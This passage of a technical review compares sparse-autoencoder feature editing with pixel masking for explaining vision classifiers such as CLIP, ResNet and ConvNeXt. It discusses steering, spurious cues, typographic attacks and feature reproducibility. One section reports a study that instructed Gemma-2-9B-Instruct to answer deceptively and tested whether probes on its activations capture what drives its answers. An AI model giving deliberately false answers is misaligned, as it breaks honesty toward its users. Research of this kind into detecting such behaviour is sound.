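In Stevens and colleagues' example, suppressing the "blue feathers" feature changed the predicted label from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. General damage to the network could also have changed the label, but it would have been less likely to produce this particular bird. Black patches, a less specific disturbance, changed the label of a flatworm image to crossword puzzle.

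The classifier's predictions changed in similar ways for three more birds. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, which has a gray chest. Suppressing the feature for a black necklace changed it from Canada warbler, which has one, to Wilson's warbler, which doesn't. Suppressing a "red feathers" feature changed it from purple finch to field sparrow.

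Stevens and colleagues offer qualitative demonstrations. They found the features by exploring an interface and present four successes, but don't report how often other features failed to produce the expected bird. They also give no changes in class score and no results for random features. The classifier was right on 79.9% of the validation images, so it probably gave some species similar scores before any edit, and a modest change could have been enough to swap them. The interface also lets users set a feature to a negative strength, which ReLU would never produce, so "suppressing" a feature may go further than ablating it.

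Stevens and colleagues contrast their method with Grad-CAM heatmaps, which suggest an explanation but offer no natural way to test it. Masking, however, is also an experiment on the classifier. They could easily have covered the jay's wing and recorded the new label. If the label had also changed to Clark's nutcracker, the feature edit would have added little in this case beyond naming the colour. If it had changed to an unrelated bird, the case for feature editing would have been stronger.

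### How many features can steer CLIP

Joseph and colleagues put numbers on feature edits. They trained SAEs on the layers of a CLIP transformer that divides the image into 32-pixel patches. CLIP can classify an image without a trained final layer, by comparing its image vector with the vectors of candidate words, and they used a vocabulary of 5,000 words. For each feature they set the strength to a fixed value in all patches and measured how the word probabilities changed:

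S_f = average over images of Σ (P̃_v − P_v)²,

where P_v is the probability of word v before the edit and P̃_v its probability afterwards. If the edit moves all the probability to one word that had almost none before, S_f is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words, S_f is close to 0.1.

A feature counts as steerable if its S_f exceeds 0.1. At a strength of 150, 1,322 (11%) of the 12,000 features sampled in layer 11 were steerable, and about 100 of those directed nearly all the probability to one word, as a "dragon" feature did. In the deeper layers, typically 10% to 15% of sampled features were steerable.

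This measures control and doesn't show what CLIP normally uses. Joseph and colleagues chose a strength of 150 because larger values had no further effect, so the test pushes each feature to its limit. They acknowledge that some features may fail because such strengths take the activations outside their usual range. A feature can also fail because its meaning covers many words. One feature promoted "sand", "desert" and "beach" together, which makes sense but lowers the score. The remaining 85% to 90% of features may therefore still be useful, and a steerable feature may play no part in an ordinary prediction.

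Features also reached more of the vocabulary than neurons did. A quarter of the features in layer 11 (some 12,000 directions) reached about 550 words, while a quarter of the neurons (192) reached about 50. Neurons reached more words per component tested, so the SAE's advantage here comes from the size of its dictionary.

### Removing misleading cues

In a second set of experiments, Joseph and colleagues ablated features to stop CLIP from relying on misleading cues. Waterbirds is a collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and CLIP tends to judge the bird by its background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour interferes with the classification of gender. To find the features for a cue, they divided the training images into those with the cue, D_A, and those without it, and selected every feature j for which

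mean of f_j on D_A > mean of f_j on the other images + τ.

The best threshold τ was chosen on validation images, separately for each layer, and all selected features were then set to zero on the test images. A strict criterion required the best accuracy both overall and in the worst group, meaning the combination of class and cue that CLIP classifies least accurately. A relaxed criterion allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4% if it rose in the worst group.

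| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds: overall | Worst group | CelebA: overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 68.81 | 22.43 | 92.78 | 77.78 |
| Best strict edit | 68.99 | 24.61 | 93.61 | 81.11 |
| Best relaxed edit | 70.07 | 36.60 | 94.72 | 86.67 |

For Waterbirds, the best layer was layer 2 under the strict criterion and layer 5 under the relaxed one. The main table in Joseph and colleagues' paper pairs the worst-group accuracy of 24.61% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but their appendix shows that these come from two different SAEs. The SAE with 71.95% overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

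The strict gains are small. All the worst-group accuracies for CelebA are multiples of 1/180, so the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% means six more correct faces out of 180. That was the best result from 58 combinations of layer and SAE. On Waterbirds, 29 of 36 combinations changed nothing, probably because the threshold chosen in the search selected no features. The relaxed gains, 16 more correct faces and about 90 more correct birds, are harder to attribute to chance, but CLIP still misclassified nearly two thirds of the worst group in Waterbirds.

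Two controls support the edits. Zeroing random features changed the result for CelebA's worst group by at most two faces. Selecting neurons by the same rule improved that result by up to five faces under the relaxed criterion but had no effect on Waterbirds. The random control is a weak test, as it was for the aircraft, because only about 1% of features are active on a given patch. Even so, zeroing random features at one layer reduced overall accuracy on Waterbirds by 4.6 points.

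The selection rule can also pick the wrong features. Most waterbirds in the Waterbirds training images appear on water. Suppose a "webbed feet" feature has a strength of 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird. If 90% of the pictures with water and 10% of those with land show waterbirds, the feature averages 0.9 on water and 0.1 on land, and the rule selects it as a background feature. Ablating it would remove legitimate evidence about the bird. Comparing pictures of the same kind of bird on different backgrounds would prevent this.

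Later work edits CLIP in other ways on the same dataset, Waterbirds. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports better overall and worst-group accuracy after removing background-related components from the attention weights, without an SAE. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) edits circuits of concepts and argues that methods limited to the last layer steer the model less effectively. Editing sparse features is therefore not the only way to improve results on Waterbirds.

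### Words written on pictures

CLIP also learned to read text in images, which makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks. If "tiger" is written across a photograph of something else, CLIP may answer "tiger". For this test, Joseph and colleagues compared each image with a copy that had a word added. The two sets differ only in the text, so the selection rule can't pick out the object's features by mistake, as it can in Waterbirds. They also included features whose directions were similar to those selected, then zeroed all 495 features, or 1% of the dictionary, in CLIP's last layer.

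The table compares this with Defense-Prefix, a method that inserts a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text input. The columns are three public test sets of misleading text, the last by Materzyńska and colleagues.

| Accuracy | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Features zeroed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
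| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance. This holds mainly for the combination, since ablation alone beat Defense-Prefix on only one test set, by 0.01. It is still their most convincing result, because the gain on the Materzyńska set is 25 points and the paired images leave little doubt about what the selected features respond to.

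### Suppressing a whole class

Instead of changing activations while the network runs, an experimenter can use a feature to change the network's weights permanently. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, did this with a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, a collection with ten classes. His SAE works on the single vector of 512 numbers that remains after the network has averaged over all positions, so the edit has no location in the image. It also has no ReLU, so strengths can be negative. For each class he picks the feature with the largest average strength, ignoring the sign, and then changes the weights of the final layer:

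w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|).

Here w_ij is the weight of neuron j in the score of class i, c_j is the jth number in the feature's direction, and α sets how strong the edit is. Changing the minus sign to a plus enhances the feature.

Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left accuracy on the other classes largely unchanged. In a photograph with both a church and a golf ball, suppressing the feature changed the label from "church" to "golf ball". The method also worked on a vision transformer. Flovik repeated the church experiment with ten SAEs trained from different random starts. The SAEs learned different features, but accuracy fell in almost the same way each time.

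Activation steering, one of Flovik's comparison methods, uses the same feature but leaves the weights unchanged. It adds a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector of every image, with the sign chosen to counteract the class. This also brought accuracy on churches close to zero with little effect on other classes. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier is about 80% accurate across 100 classes, steering and weight editing suppressed "aquarium fish" similarly. Strong weight edits harmed other classes more there than on Imagenette. Flovik attributes this to the SAE, whose features overlapped more between classes, rather than to the editing method.

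The two methods differ more than these results suggest. The table shows both applied to the two-neuron example, with α = 1 for the weight edit and a subtraction of 2 · d₁ for steering.

| "Blue jay" score | Blue and bars, x = (3, 1) | Bars only, x = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature ablation | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Weight edit | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Activation steering | 1.5 | −1.0 |

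Only ablation leaves the patch without blue unchanged. Steering subtracts the same amount whether or not blue is present. The weight edit disables the first neuron, which "bars" also uses, so it brings back the problem of shared neurons that the SAE was meant to solve.

Because the last layer of a ResNet-18 is linear, steering just before it shifts each class's score by a fixed amount, whatever the image. Adding a constant to each class's score would have the same effect. Subtracting a large number from the church score, for example, stops a classifier from predicting "church" and requires no knowledge of its features. Bringing one class to zero accuracy is therefore a weak test of whether a feature represents that class. Flovik also adapted ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, and it suppressed the class equally well using one example image and no SAE. He counts permanence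 as an advantage of weight edits over steering, but at this layer the constants could be stored in the network just as permanently.

Flovik found a feature that responded to tower-like shapes in pictures of both churches and old petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which he attributes to the other evidence in church pictures, such as steeples and stained glass. This explanation is plausible, and masking could test it. If he is right, hiding the column of an old petrol pump should change the label more often than hiding a church tower.

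### Which studies also masked pixels

Most of these studies compared feature edits with other ways of changing the network, or with no change at all.

| Study | Main comparisons for the feature edit | Pixel masking |
|---|---|---|
| Stevens and colleagues | Unedited prediction | No |
| Joseph and colleagues | Random features, neurons, Defense-Prefix | No |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | Unedited CLIP, reconstruction alone, other ways of adapting CLIP | No |
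| Flovik | ROME, activation steering | No |
| Sharma | Random features, reconstruction alone | Yes, by blurring patches |

The missing comparison with pixel masking would have been easiest for typographic attacks. Joseph and colleagues added the words to their tuning images, so they could have recorded each word's position and covered it. If covering the word restored more correct labels than zeroing 495 features, the features would not have captured all of the text's influence. If it restored fewer, the mask might have caused errors, or the word might have hidden part of the image that CLIP needed for classification.

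## Whether a sparse feature means and causes what its label says

Covering a word in a photograph removes it from CLIP's input, regardless of how CLIP represents text. Zeroing 495 features has the same effect only if those features represent written words and CLIP relies on them. Explaining a classifier by editing features therefore requires assumptions that masking does not. Each feature must describe the patch where it is active, its label must be correct, and the network must use it. Another SAE should also find the feature, and the edited activations should resemble ones that a photograph could produce.

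### The patch where a feature is active

By a late layer of a transformer, self-attention has mixed information from the whole image into each patch's vector, so a feature that is active on a patch of floor may not be about floors. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) presents CaFE (Causal Feature Explanation), a method for finding the parts of the image that make a feature active. It treats the feature's strength on one patch as the output to explain, as other methods treat a class score.

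Han and colleagues trained an SAE on each layer of a large CLIP transformer, ViT-L/14, with 500 million patches from ImageNet. To explain a feature in a given image, they use AttnLRP to trace its strength at a patch back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to the pixels. AttnLRP works layer by layer, dividing each value among the inputs that contributed to it. This produces a heatmap of the patches that drive the feature.

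Han and colleagues call one feature "Despair". It was most active on a background patch of floor, but the heatmap highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. Another feature, "roaring face", is active only when eyes and a nose appear as well as an open mouth. Someone who looked only at the most active patches could easily have missed these conditions.

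They tested the AttnLRP heatmaps with an insertion test, which adds patches to a blank image in the heatmap's order and records the feature's strength instead of a class score. This restored the feature much faster than adding patches in the order of the feature's own activations. AttnLRP also did better than KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients. Its improvement over the activations was modest for features that were active near the part of the image that caused them.

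Masking here helps to interpret sparse features, so it complements feature editing as well as competing with it. But a mostly blank image may shift a feature's strength, just as it shifts a class score. A good insertion order also doesn't prove that a feature needs two things at once. Computing the interaction between the mouth and the eyes, as was done earlier for class scores, would show whether "roaring face" needs both.

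To find out how common such mismatches are, Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of every layer by hand. They found few before layer 9, all active only on the class token. The share of mismatched features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. With 100 features per layer, the 95% confidence interval for that peak is roughly 8% to 22%, and they acknowledge that the classification was subjective. They also used Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first features to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest. These features tend to be broader than later ones, so the first 100 may not be typical.

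Even so, 14% is enough to affect a comparison with masking. If an experimenter ablates "Despair" and then covers the patches where it was active, the mask hides some floor and leaves the pills visible. The mask should instead cover the patches that cause the feature to activate.

A direction can also be weakly active where its concept is absent. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues studied concept vectors, which are directions that stand for a named concept such as "person", in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025). In one photograph, the "person" direction was fairly active on a dog reflected in a car mirror. In a collection of images of surface materials, at most about 40% of the patches that belonged to a concept scored above the cutoff for the top 2% of patches from images without it.

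The highest scores were more reliable. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, Goldberg and colleagues detected concepts with an F1 score of 0.83 from the most active patch alone, and 0.67 when they averaged over all patches. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.) Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only the top 5–10% of a concept's own patches exceeded. The threshold mattered little for SAE features, probably because training for sparsity already suppresses weak activations, so the warning applies less to SAEs than to other kinds of concept vector.

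Goldberg and colleagues also used LIME, SHAP and RISE to locate concepts in images. For most methods and collections, the heatmaps matched hand-drawn outlines better when they explained similarity to the image's own most active patches rather than to the general concept vector. So masking can help interpret directions that don't come from an SAE.

### What activates a feature and what it adds

A label can correctly describe when a feature is active and still be wrong about what an edit changes. Labels usually come from the images that most activate a feature, which show what the encoder responds to, whereas ablation removes what the decoder adds. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a study of language models, treats encoding and decoding as separate operations that may differ in how interpretable they are. In the earlier two-neuron example, the encoder computed "blue" as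 the first neuron minus the second, reading along (1, −1), while the decoder wrote along (1, 0).

A feature's top images are also ambiguous when they share several properties. One bird feature was most active on pale tail feathers, but the same images also fitted a feature for the tail's pose, a prominent tail or birds in flight. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) strengthened the feature and turned the edited activations back into an image. The tail became whiter, which supported the colour explanation.

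The method edits patch vectors just before the encoder's last layer. It changes only the patches where the feature is most active, using at least four and enough to cover 80% of the feature's total strength. The edited vectors pass through the last layer, and a separately trained decoder draws an image from the result.

To test whether the pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra information about a feature and two new photographs, and asked it to predict which photograph activated the feature more. The photographs were similar overall but activated the feature to very different degrees. The benchmark had 1,000 features with five pairs each, and guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with an average over four image collections and two encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

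| Information about the feature | Average | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text label written from top images | 63.6 | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.8 | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 67.5 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Top and low-activation images | 71.7 | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All three | 72.7 | 74.8 | 76.2 |

Adding reconstructions to the top and low-activation images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, by one point on average. Adding low-activation images to the top images raised accuracy by five points and required no edit to the network. If each combination had its own 5,000 pairs, the standard error of a single accuracy would be about 0.6 points, so some of the individual gains from reconstructions could be due to chance. A small real benefit is still likely, because accuracy rose in all but one combination.

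However, the test may undervalue the reconstructions. It measures how well someone can predict when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, while the reconstructions show what the feature's decoder direction adds. For feature editing, a better test would have someone predict which class scores will fall after ablation. The change from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker is an informal example of such a prediction. The reconstructions can also be misleading, since the decoder that draws the images may add details that usually accompany a property even if the feature doesn't represent them.

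In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) label a feature using a model that can describe pictures. In the basic version of their method, they feed a white image instead of real photographs into the model's vision encoder and add the feature's direction at every position. They then prompt the model to describe the image and use its answer as the label. A hybrid version adds the direction while the model processes the images that activate the feature most strongly.

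They compared these labels with ones that the same model wrote from top images alone. In one version of the top images, they hid all patches where the feature was inactive, and in another they marked the active patches with a coloured overlay. To score a label, they generated images from it and compared how strongly these and random photographs activated the feature. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance.

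| How the model got its information | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a white image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top images with overlay | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, inactive patches hidden | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid with overlay | 0.838 | 0.833 |

By this measure, labels from steering alone were worse than labels from top images. Steering along random directions of the same length produced substantially worse labels than steering with the features, so the features themselves supplied some of the information. The hybrid was best in both models. The score again depends on what activates the feature, so steering labels may have lost some points for correctly describing what the feature adds. Labels from top images were also better when they agreed with the steering label, so agreement is a useful check.

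Labels based on top images sometimes wrongly named a foreground object instead of the background. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features with the largest gaps, in either direction, between how well steering and top images located the active region. Steering often described a background, such as thin branches with berries, when the top-image label named the bird sitting on them. With the overlay, this happened for 125 features in each model, or 42% of the 300 (the paper gives 47.7% for Gemma 3, which doesn't match its own count). With inactive patches hidden, it happened for 23 features in Gemma 3 and 19 in InternVL3.

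Simple pixel masking thus seems to prevent most of these errors, although the two versions may not have used the same 300 features. But hiding the surroundings also lowered the AUROC in Gemma 3 from 0.791 to 0.723, possibly because some features, such as "Despair", depend on parts of the image where they aren't active. The 300 features are an extreme group, so these counts don't show how often labels are wrong in general.

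### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Even a correctly labelled feature may have no influence on the decision. The most direct evidence here comes from a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed it to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". A linear probe on the layer 20 activations distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. But a probe is a weighted sum that researchers fit to the activations afterwards, so the network may not use the information the probe detects.

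Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to the feature's strength. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then ablated groups of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

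| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by match with the probe and by strength | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best match with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features that best matched the probe shifted the probe's output three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference, because removing the best-matching features took away more of the activation vector's length (13.9% against 5.7%). The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues derived the rankings from half the statements and tested the ablation on the other half. The gap between features high in both rankings and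 features high only in the probe's ranking was smaller there, 12.2% against 8.5%.

The paper's title is broader than its results. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model did use some of the information the probe detected. Selecting features by direction alone was a poor choice because it ignored how strongly they were active. In a linear layer, ablating feature i lowers the score by f_i(w · d_i), and the feature's match with the probe reflects only w · d_i, not the activation f_i. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activation strength into account, the selected features changed nearly three times as many answers and shifted the probe's output the most.

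This result comes from one model, one layer and one task, and the "decision" is a word. For image classifiers, it should matter most in layers far from the output. In the last linear layer, an active feature that is aligned with a class's weights necessarily affects that class's score. Several layers earlier, a probe might find a "landing gear" feature in every image of a Boeing 737 even if the classifier doesn't use it later.

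Averages over many images can also hide a feature's influence. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), another study of language models, the effect attributed to an ablation includes a covariance as well as a term for the mean activation. In simplified form,

average effect = mean(f) · mean(s) + cov(f, s),

where f is the feature's strength and s the drop in the score per unit of strength removed. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 on a tenth of the images and 0 on the rest, with s = 0.9 where it is active and −0.1 elsewhere. The mean of s is then 0, and so is the product of the means. Yet ablation lowers the score by 0.9 on every image where the feature is active. A search that multiplied averages would discard this feature.

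Ablation can also miss a feature that the network depends on. In a small artificial network with known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) distinguishes finding the right direction from activating it at the right time. An SAE may contain a direction that exactly matches a true feature, while its encoder fails to activate it when that feature is present. Ablating it would then change nothing, even if the network depends heavily on the true feature.

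### Whether another training run finds the same feature

An SAE starts training from random weights, and different starting weights lead to a different dictionary. If a "blue feathers" feature appeared in only one of five SAEs, it would be hard to regard it as part of the classifier. Li tested this by ablating a feature and then its match from another SAE trained on the same layer. The matching pairs features one-to-one so that their directions agree as closely as possible overall.

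The comparison looks at the encoder's output vectors for all patches. If δ is the change caused by one ablation and δ′ the change caused by its match, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the original effect. A match with an effect in exactly the same direction but half as large would just pass.

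Li trained five SAEs for each setting and sampled 128 features from each, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. The vision transformers were DINOv2 and SigLIP. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images with text. Li used the setting in the second row to develop the test.

| Setting | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 11.9% | 7.8% |
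| DINOv2, layer 11, 6,144 features | 40.5% | not computed |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 41.3% | 33.0% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 69.9% | 57.5% |

Chance can't explain these passes. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, and none passed with SAEs whose directions stayed random. The limit of 0.25 is a choice, but layer 6 would still do poorly with a different one. Only 16.3% of its pairs would pass with a limit of 0.5.

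Halving the dictionary raised the pass rate in layer 11 of DINOv2 from 40.5% to 69.9%. A larger dictionary can separate finer properties, but this result suggests that its individual features may be less reproducible. Li also trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images, or about a million activation vectors for DINOv2, while Stevens and colleagues used 100 million vectors for CLIP. More varied training data might make the features more stable.

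Similar directions don't guarantee similar edits, because two features may be active on different patches. At the edited layer, the same kind of error equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ the similarity of their strengths across patches, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.71 = 0.29, which is above the limit even though the directions are close. Using this error to predict the result at the output was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three main settings. It isn't a complete substitute, since one pair kept an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output when Li tested it on new images.

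Few of the failed matches occur because the second SAE divides one feature into several. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to the original one. The number of passing pairs rose only slightly, from 304 to 345 in layer 6 of DINOv2 and from 1,790 to 1,852 with the smaller dictionary.

Results can be more stable across SAEs when the test is less demanding. For example, all ten of Flovik's SAEs could suppress "church". Li uses a stricter test that compares the changes in every output vector. Agreement on the stricter test is necessary for an explanation that names a specific feature, but may not be necessary to show only that some direction controls "church".

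Li also wanted to know whether matching features keep the same label but could name too few of them. Only 3 to 65 of the 640 sampled features had at least half of their total strength inside the outlines of everyday objects. Even with more names, agreement between SAEs can't show that a label is right, because five SAEs may all learn the same feature and people may misread it the same way each time.

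### Activations that no photograph produces

Editing a sparse feature avoids the grey square left by pixel masking, but it can still give the network's later layers an unnatural input, which is harder to notice than a square in the image. Subtracting "blue" from a blue jay's vector leaves the jay's crest, black bars and outline without its colour. If no photograph produces that combination, the later layers may respond to its unfamiliarity as well as to the missing blue.

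The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a vector is, taking into account which of its values normally vary together:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

Here a is the edited vector, μ the average of unedited vectors, and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose "blue" and "black bars" both have an average strength of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 across bird patches, with a correlation of 0.9. In an average patch, setting only "blue" to zero gives D = 4.6. Setting both to zero gives D = 2.1, because patches with little of either are fairly common. The more specific edit produces more unusual activations, so ablating features precisely can make the result harder to trust.

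*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that edited representations often diverge from a network's natural ones across a wide range of intervention methods. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for language models that score answers, checks for this automatically. By default, it flags an edited activation if D exceeds 2. It then classifies the edit as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in the output, and as "pernicious" otherwise.

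A limit of 2 on D would flag nearly every vector, because D is typically about √768, or 28, for normally distributed vectors of 768 numbers, even without an edit. The limit should be based on the distances of unedited vectors. A threshold on the size of the effect also can't separate a harmful edit from a successful one, because removing a feature that the network depends on should have a large effect too.

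Gu and colleagues' image decoder provides another way to test whether a photograph could produce the edited activations. If one could, decoding the activations into an image and encoding that image again should reproduce the intended change. The monitored feature moved in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases for class-token features, which they edited through combinations of patch features, but in only 64.4% for single patch features, where chance would give 50%. Gu and colleagues attribute the failures to limitations of both the SAE and the image decoder, so unusual activations are only one possible cause.

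Their experiments also show that the size of an edit is a poor guide to the damage it does, so keeping edits small is not enough. They changed class-token features either along the raw gradient or along a combination of patch-feature directions, editing the same patches by the same total amount. The reconstructed image collapsed once edits along the gradient exceeded about 1% of the patch vectors' total length, while the target kept responding fairly steadily to edits along the feature directions up to about 20%. SAE directions therefore seem to stay closer to natural activations than arbitrary ones do, at least as judged by this decoder.

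Tiwari and colleagues could check that their language model still gave a valid answer after each ablation. An image classifier always returns one of its classes, so an invalid answer can't reveal a problem. Experimenters could instead adapt the methods for measuring missingness bias, by ablating randomly chosen features that are active on the image, with about the same total strength as the feature under test, and recording whether the predictions shift towards a few unrelated classes. Sharma's comparison with unedited reconstructions can't replace this check, because an SAE that reconstructs ordinary vectors well may still produce strange ones when a feature is removed. For the blue jay, experimenters could compare the edited vectors with those of real birds that have similar markings but no blue.

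## Masking and feature editing compared on the same images

Masking removes everything in one region of an image, whereas feature ablation removes one learned property from every patch the experimenter edits. Both can lower the class score, but they measure different things, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

A simplified classifier makes the difference exact. Assume that each patch's activation vector depends only on that patch, and that the class score is a sum over all patches i and features j:

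score = Σ_i Σ_j a_ij · v_j.

Here a_ij is the strength of feature j on patch i, and v_j is how much one unit of that feature adds to the score. The table shows the products a_ij v_j for an invented photograph of a jay.

| Patch | Blue | Black bars | Leaves | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left wing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Right wing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Branch above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch below | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
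| All patches | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Masking the left wing removes a row and lowers the score by 3. Ablating "blue" everywhere removes a column and lowers it by 4. Ablating "blue" on the left wing alone removes a single cell and lowers it by 2. In a real network, hiding the wing also changes the vectors of other patches, the replacement value adds content, and later layers don't simply add up the contributions.

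### Colours, backgrounds and duplicates

Colour seems to be the clearest case for feature editing. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the revised version of Stevens and colleagues' paper, reports that the "red feathers" edit changed the prediction from purple finch to field sparrow, a bird with similar wing banding but no red. A grey square over the finch's head and neck would have hidden the beak and the shape of the head along with the red.

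Masking can remove only colour if the replacement values come from a greyscale copy of the same photograph. The masked region then keeps its brightness, edges and outline. Using a blurred copy instead removes detail and keeps colour. Whether a mask removes a region or a property therefore depends partly on the replacement values. Feature editing still has a clear advantage for properties that no simple image filter can remove, such as whatever the "Rio de Janeiro" feature in CLIP represents.

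Masking is harder to use when a cue is spread over the background. If a classifier recognises a waterbird partly by the water, hiding one patch of water may not change the prediction, because plenty of water remains, and hiding all of it replaces most of the photograph. Ablating a "water" feature on all patches avoids both problems, but restricting the edit to background patches might not work, because a patch's position inside the network doesn't always represent that patch of the image. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that background patches in a ViT-B/16 had responses strongly correlated with the class token, which encodes the class. Yet masking more than half of the image, starting with the patches that scored highest on this measure, didn't reduce accuracy. So an edit at background positions could remove information about the bird, even though a mask over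 the same area would not.

When a cue appears twice, such as two visible engines on an aircraft, masking either one alone may leave the score unchanged. Ablating an "engine" feature everywhere removes both without anyone having to locate them. But the resulting drop in score doesn't show whether one engine would have been enough, which can be tested by masking each engine separately and then both together.

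A property carried by several features causes the opposite problem. An SAE may represent blue partly as "blue feathers" and partly as "blue against white". A mask over the wing removes both, while ablating one feature leaves the other. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) found a similar case for a property that isn't visible, a patch's place in the image. In a vision transformer that adds position vectors at the input, they found 20 features out of 3,840 that mostly responded to particular rows or columns. They measured how similar the activation vectors of neighbouring patches were when only position could make them similar. Zeroing a few of the features reduced this similarity only slightly, and most of the drop came when they zeroed the last few as well.

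A linear probe identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time in the unedited network and 22.9% of the time with all 20 features zeroed. But these features didn't contain all the information about position. Adding back the SAE's reconstruction error raised the probe's accuracy to between 57% and 93% across the four models that Mannes and colleagues tested. A group of features can therefore appear to contain a property partly because the experimenter has discarded the SAE's error.

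### Eight features in photographs of aircraft

Sharma applied pixel masking and feature editing to the same photographs, which came from the 10,000-image FGVC-Aircraft collection. Sharma cropped the images to the aircraft and split them 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. The classifier, a ConvNeXt-Tiny pretrained on ImageNet, reached 92.2% accuracy on 70 aircraft families. The sparse autoencoder's reconstructions explained 99.78% of the variance in the test activations.

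For each feature, Sharma collected the 50 test patches on which it was strongest, then inspected the 100 features with the highest average strength on their 50 patches. From these, Sharma chose eight features by hand, looking for recognisable and varied aircraft parts. The feature names are approximate. The "rear landing gear" feature, for example, also responded to the area around the engines, and all of its top 50 patches came from Boeing 737s.

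For each of the 400 cases, Sharma blurred the selected patch, then the 3 × 3 block around it, and repeated both blurs at a random patch elsewhere in the image. In separate runs, Sharma zeroed the feature at its strongest position and at all 49 positions, with a random feature as the control. Sharma measured the drops from zeroing features against an unedited SAE reconstruction, so they exclude the drop caused by reconstruction.

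| Intervention | Drop in class score | Drop in margin | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the selected patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur the selected 3 × 3 block | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Ablate the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Ablate a random feature at one position | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
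| Ablate the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Ablate a random feature at all positions | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

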